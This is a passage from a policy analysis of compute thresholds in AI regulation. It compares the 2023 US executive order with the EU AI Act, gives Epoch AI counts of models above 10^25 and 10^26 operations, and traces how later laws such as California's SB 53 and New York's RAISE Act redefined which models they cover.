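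The experts probably undercounted. Google had announced Gemini Ultra two days before the deal, and Epoch AI later estimated that training it took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much compute as GPT-4.

### How much the European comparison shows

The European rules also required more of developers than the American ones once a model crossed the threshold. The table uses the duties that Heim and Koessler list.

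| | Executive order | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | Out | In |
| Duties above the threshold | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| General-purpose models below it | No reports | Lighter duties, and the Commission can move a model into the stricter tier |

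Europe set a lower threshold than the United States but attached heavier duties to it, whereas Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb would pair heavier duties with a higher threshold. GPT-4 fell below the American threshold but not the European one, which suggests that companies could not dictate scope everywhere they lobbied. Google failed to prevent a compute threshold, and Aleph Alpha failed to keep the European law from regulating models.

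But the companies did win a good deal. The Parliament had first proposed substantial duties for all foundation models, and the final text applied most of those duties to very few models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Microsoft got roughly what it had asked for, a stricter tier confined to the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory considers this a victory for the industry. That is a reasonable view of the duties, but less so of the exemption of existing models, which distinguished the American threshold.

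Some differences between the two cases have little to do with lobbying. European legislators were passing a law that covered many kinds of harm, including violations of fundamental rights. Biden was relying on a national security statute, and his lawyers had reason to be cautious about how much he demanded. Industrial policy also differed. A government that wanted to protect Mistral had no reason to oppose a threshold that covered OpenAI and Google, as long as it was above Mistral's models. American officials had no similar industrial reason to include GPT-4. The lower European threshold may therefore partly reflect start-ups' lobbying at the national level, as well as firmness toward the large American companies.

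The duties for general-purpose models, which covered GPT-4, began to apply in August 2025, more than two years after OpenAI released it. Developers were given until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

### The models above each threshold

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations runs to mid-2025. The table combines it with the models' announcement dates.

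| Training compute | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^25 | 4 models from 3 developers | 33 models from 12 developers |
| Above 10^26 | None | 2 models from 2 developers, one of them uncertain |

The four models of 2023 are GPT-4, its successor GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2. Inflection-2 is at the European threshold but not clearly above it.

By mid-2025 OpenAI had eight of the 33 models on the list, Google had six and Anthropic had five. Meta, Mistral, Inflection, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu had two each. Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. Six of the twelve developers (Mistral, xAI, Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco) never joined the White House commitments. Microsoft and IBM, which both took part in the American debate, had no models on the list.

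The European threshold soon covered more than two or three American laboratories. Mistral itself probably crossed it in February 2024 with Mistral Large, less than three months after the deal. Epoch AI estimates from the model's reported cost that its training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small error could mean that it fell below the threshold. Mistral Large 2, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, matched GPT-4 in training compute. The models on the list are still expensive and come from well-funded organizations, with none from an academic group or volunteer project.

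The exact counts are uncertain. Epoch AI had no numerical estimate for eight of the 33 models and included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It also could not confidently rule out 22 other models.

The first model known to have passed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its estimated total of 4.6 × 10^26 is about 22 times GPT-4's. xAI released it in February 2025, four weeks after President Trump revoked the executive order. No publicly available model is known to have passed the order's general threshold during the almost 15 months it was in force.

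The order also covered training runs in progress, and a run that large takes months, so xAI very likely did much of the work on Grok-3 while the reporting duty was in force. It is unclear whether xAI reported the run to the Commerce Department. Companies had to report to the government but did not have to publish their reports, so the lack of a public report is little evidence that xAI did not file one.

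The second model is less certain. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26, but labels the figure speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 likely. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to a 2025 California bill, names OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed 10^26. The OpenAI model is presumably GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10^25. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and GPT-4.5 would be over the threshold if its estimate were too low by a factor of 1.6.

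A later summary on Epoch AI's website, which links to polling from July 2026, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, only slightly more than Grok-3. Leading developers publish so little about training compute that the actual largest run may well be bigger.

### What the count means for the arguments of 2023

Officials had expected the American threshold to cover the next generation of leading models. At the growth rate Henshall reported, training runs would have reached it about 14 months after GPT-4, but the first known model to do so came 23 months after. In September 2024 Belfield expected government testing to begin in earnest with GPT-5, Gemini 2, Claude 4 and Llama 4. Of these, only the largest Claude 4 model has an Epoch AI estimate above 10^26. The largest Llama 4 model, still in training when Epoch AI counted it, had used about half that much compute.

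AI Now's complaint about existing products therefore holds up well for the United States. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were all released after the order and widely used, but Epoch AI estimates that all three were below the order's threshold. Ratner's and Ng's fears for small firms look weaker. The first company to cross the threshold was new, since Musk announced it in July 2023, but it was not small, as *SB 53 FAQs* puts its value at $18 billion in early 2024.

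The one real exception was in biology. The order set a separate threshold of only 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations. Its training data included protein structures as well as sequences, but it seems to have been the kind of model the order was meant to cover. If so, the order covered ESM3 before it covered any general-purpose chatbot.

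A fixed threshold also covers more developers every year. In May 2025, Epoch AI's central estimates were that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and 235 by 2030 (range 61 to 528). The projection counts each new training run once and leaves out obscure models, so a regulator might face more. Epoch AI expected only about 11 new models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, so a threshold that rose with the frontier would stay narrow. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would gradually turn into something like the broad regulation that critics of licensing had feared.

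A lower threshold would have covered models much sooner. By May 2025 at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, ten times as many as were on the list for 10^25. The threshold of 10^27 that Jason Matheny originally proposed might have covered no models for almost four years. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he expected no new run of that size until 2027.

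### How capable models stayed below

Part of the delay came from a shortage of chips. You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for about three months, and the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Developers had also found ways to improve a model that used less compute.

One was more efficient training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. It has many parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

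6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained its model with a third of the compute set by the European threshold and a thirtieth of that set by the American one. It reported results comparable to those of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which used about twelve times as much compute. No DeepSeek model appears in Epoch AI's list of 33 models.

Epoch AI's test of its own method gives a rough measure of this effect. Epoch AI estimated certain models' training compute from their benchmark scores, as if the actual figures were unknown. DeepSeek-V2 had used 1.0 × 10^24 operations but scored like a model with 4.6 × 10^24. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had used 7.9 × 10^24 but scored like one with 1.5 × 10^25. The estimate put Qwen above the European threshold, although its actual compute was below it.

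After the main training run, a developer can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to teach it to work through problems step by step. The finished model then uses more compute on each answer, which compute thresholds don't include. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3 and released it on January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The extra training took little compute compared with training a new model of the next size up.

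OpenAI also moved away from scaling up pre-training. If it had kept to its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training. According to Transformer, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because reasoning training offered similar gains for much less money. If Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 is about right, the pre-training of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2025, stayed below a threshold that officials had set in 2023 to cover GPT-4's successor.

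The definition of training matters more than it did. When fine-tuning added about 1% to total training compute, leaving it out made little difference. Transformer reports that the compute used for reasoning training has since grown and is becoming comparable to that used for pre-training. A company near the threshold could therefore be covered or exempt depending on whether the rule counts both.

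Google warned in October 2023 that developers would get better performance from fewer operations, and they have. It proposed tests as a remedy, but reasoning models have also made tests harder to interpret, because a model's score now depends on how long the tester lets it think. For a similar reason, Epoch AI gave up inferring the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores.

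### How later rules changed the scope

American legislators kept 10^26 but soon stopped relying on it alone.

| Rule | Compute | Condition on money |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | Above 10^26 | None |
| SB 1047, California, final text of 2024 | Above 10^26 | The training run's compute cost more than $100 million |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Above 10^26 | The run's compute cost more than $100 million |
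| SB 53, California, 2025 | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |

**SB 1047** would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and undergo audits. Its first version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have applied to models that reached that performance with less compute. The legislature replaced this with the cost condition. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the condition would have gradually raised the compute threshold in practice. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, a $100 million run that reached 10^26 operations in 2024 would reach 2 × 10^26 in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

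**SB 53**, which Newsom signed a year later, is mainly about transparency. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Every developer above 10^26 has to publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to answer the bill's opponents:

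- They raised the revenue figure from $100 million.
- They dropped models below the compute threshold altogether.
- They removed the independent audits planned for 2030.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department now sends the legislature recommendations every year instead.

After the last change, legislators must pass another bill to move the threshold, which matters because the number becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve. Anthropic supported SB 53, while two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

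The revenue condition and the compute threshold benefit different companies. A start-up that raises enough money for a run of 10^26 operations but sells very little has only the lighter duties. A company that never trains such a model has no duties under the law, whatever its revenue, so a developer as efficient as DeepSeek stays outside the law as long as it keeps below 10^26. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes the definition as aimed at the largest AI companies.

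A threshold of 10^26 operations covered no model on sale in 2023, but by the time California's SB 53 took effect, Grok-3, which exceeded it, had been available for almost a year. Its developer did not have to publish a transparency report on it retroactively, because that requirement applies when a company releases a new or substantially modified model. The duty to report incidents, however, covers older frontier models too.

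Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), considered New York's **RAISE Act** similar to SB 53. But the version that the legislature passed went further by also covering models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This would have covered some models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, though not the cheapest distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

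Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned Altman and Amodei in 2023, introduced a bill in September 2025 that again set the threshold at 10^26, with no revenue condition. It would bar companies from deploying a model above that level unless they took part in a federal testing program, which is much closer to the licensing discussed at the 2023 hearings than anything in the executive order. The federal proposals of 2026 define the models they cover in different ways. Anthropic's framework combines 10^25 with a test of company size, while the Trump administration's reported voluntary framework covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so it needs no fixed number.
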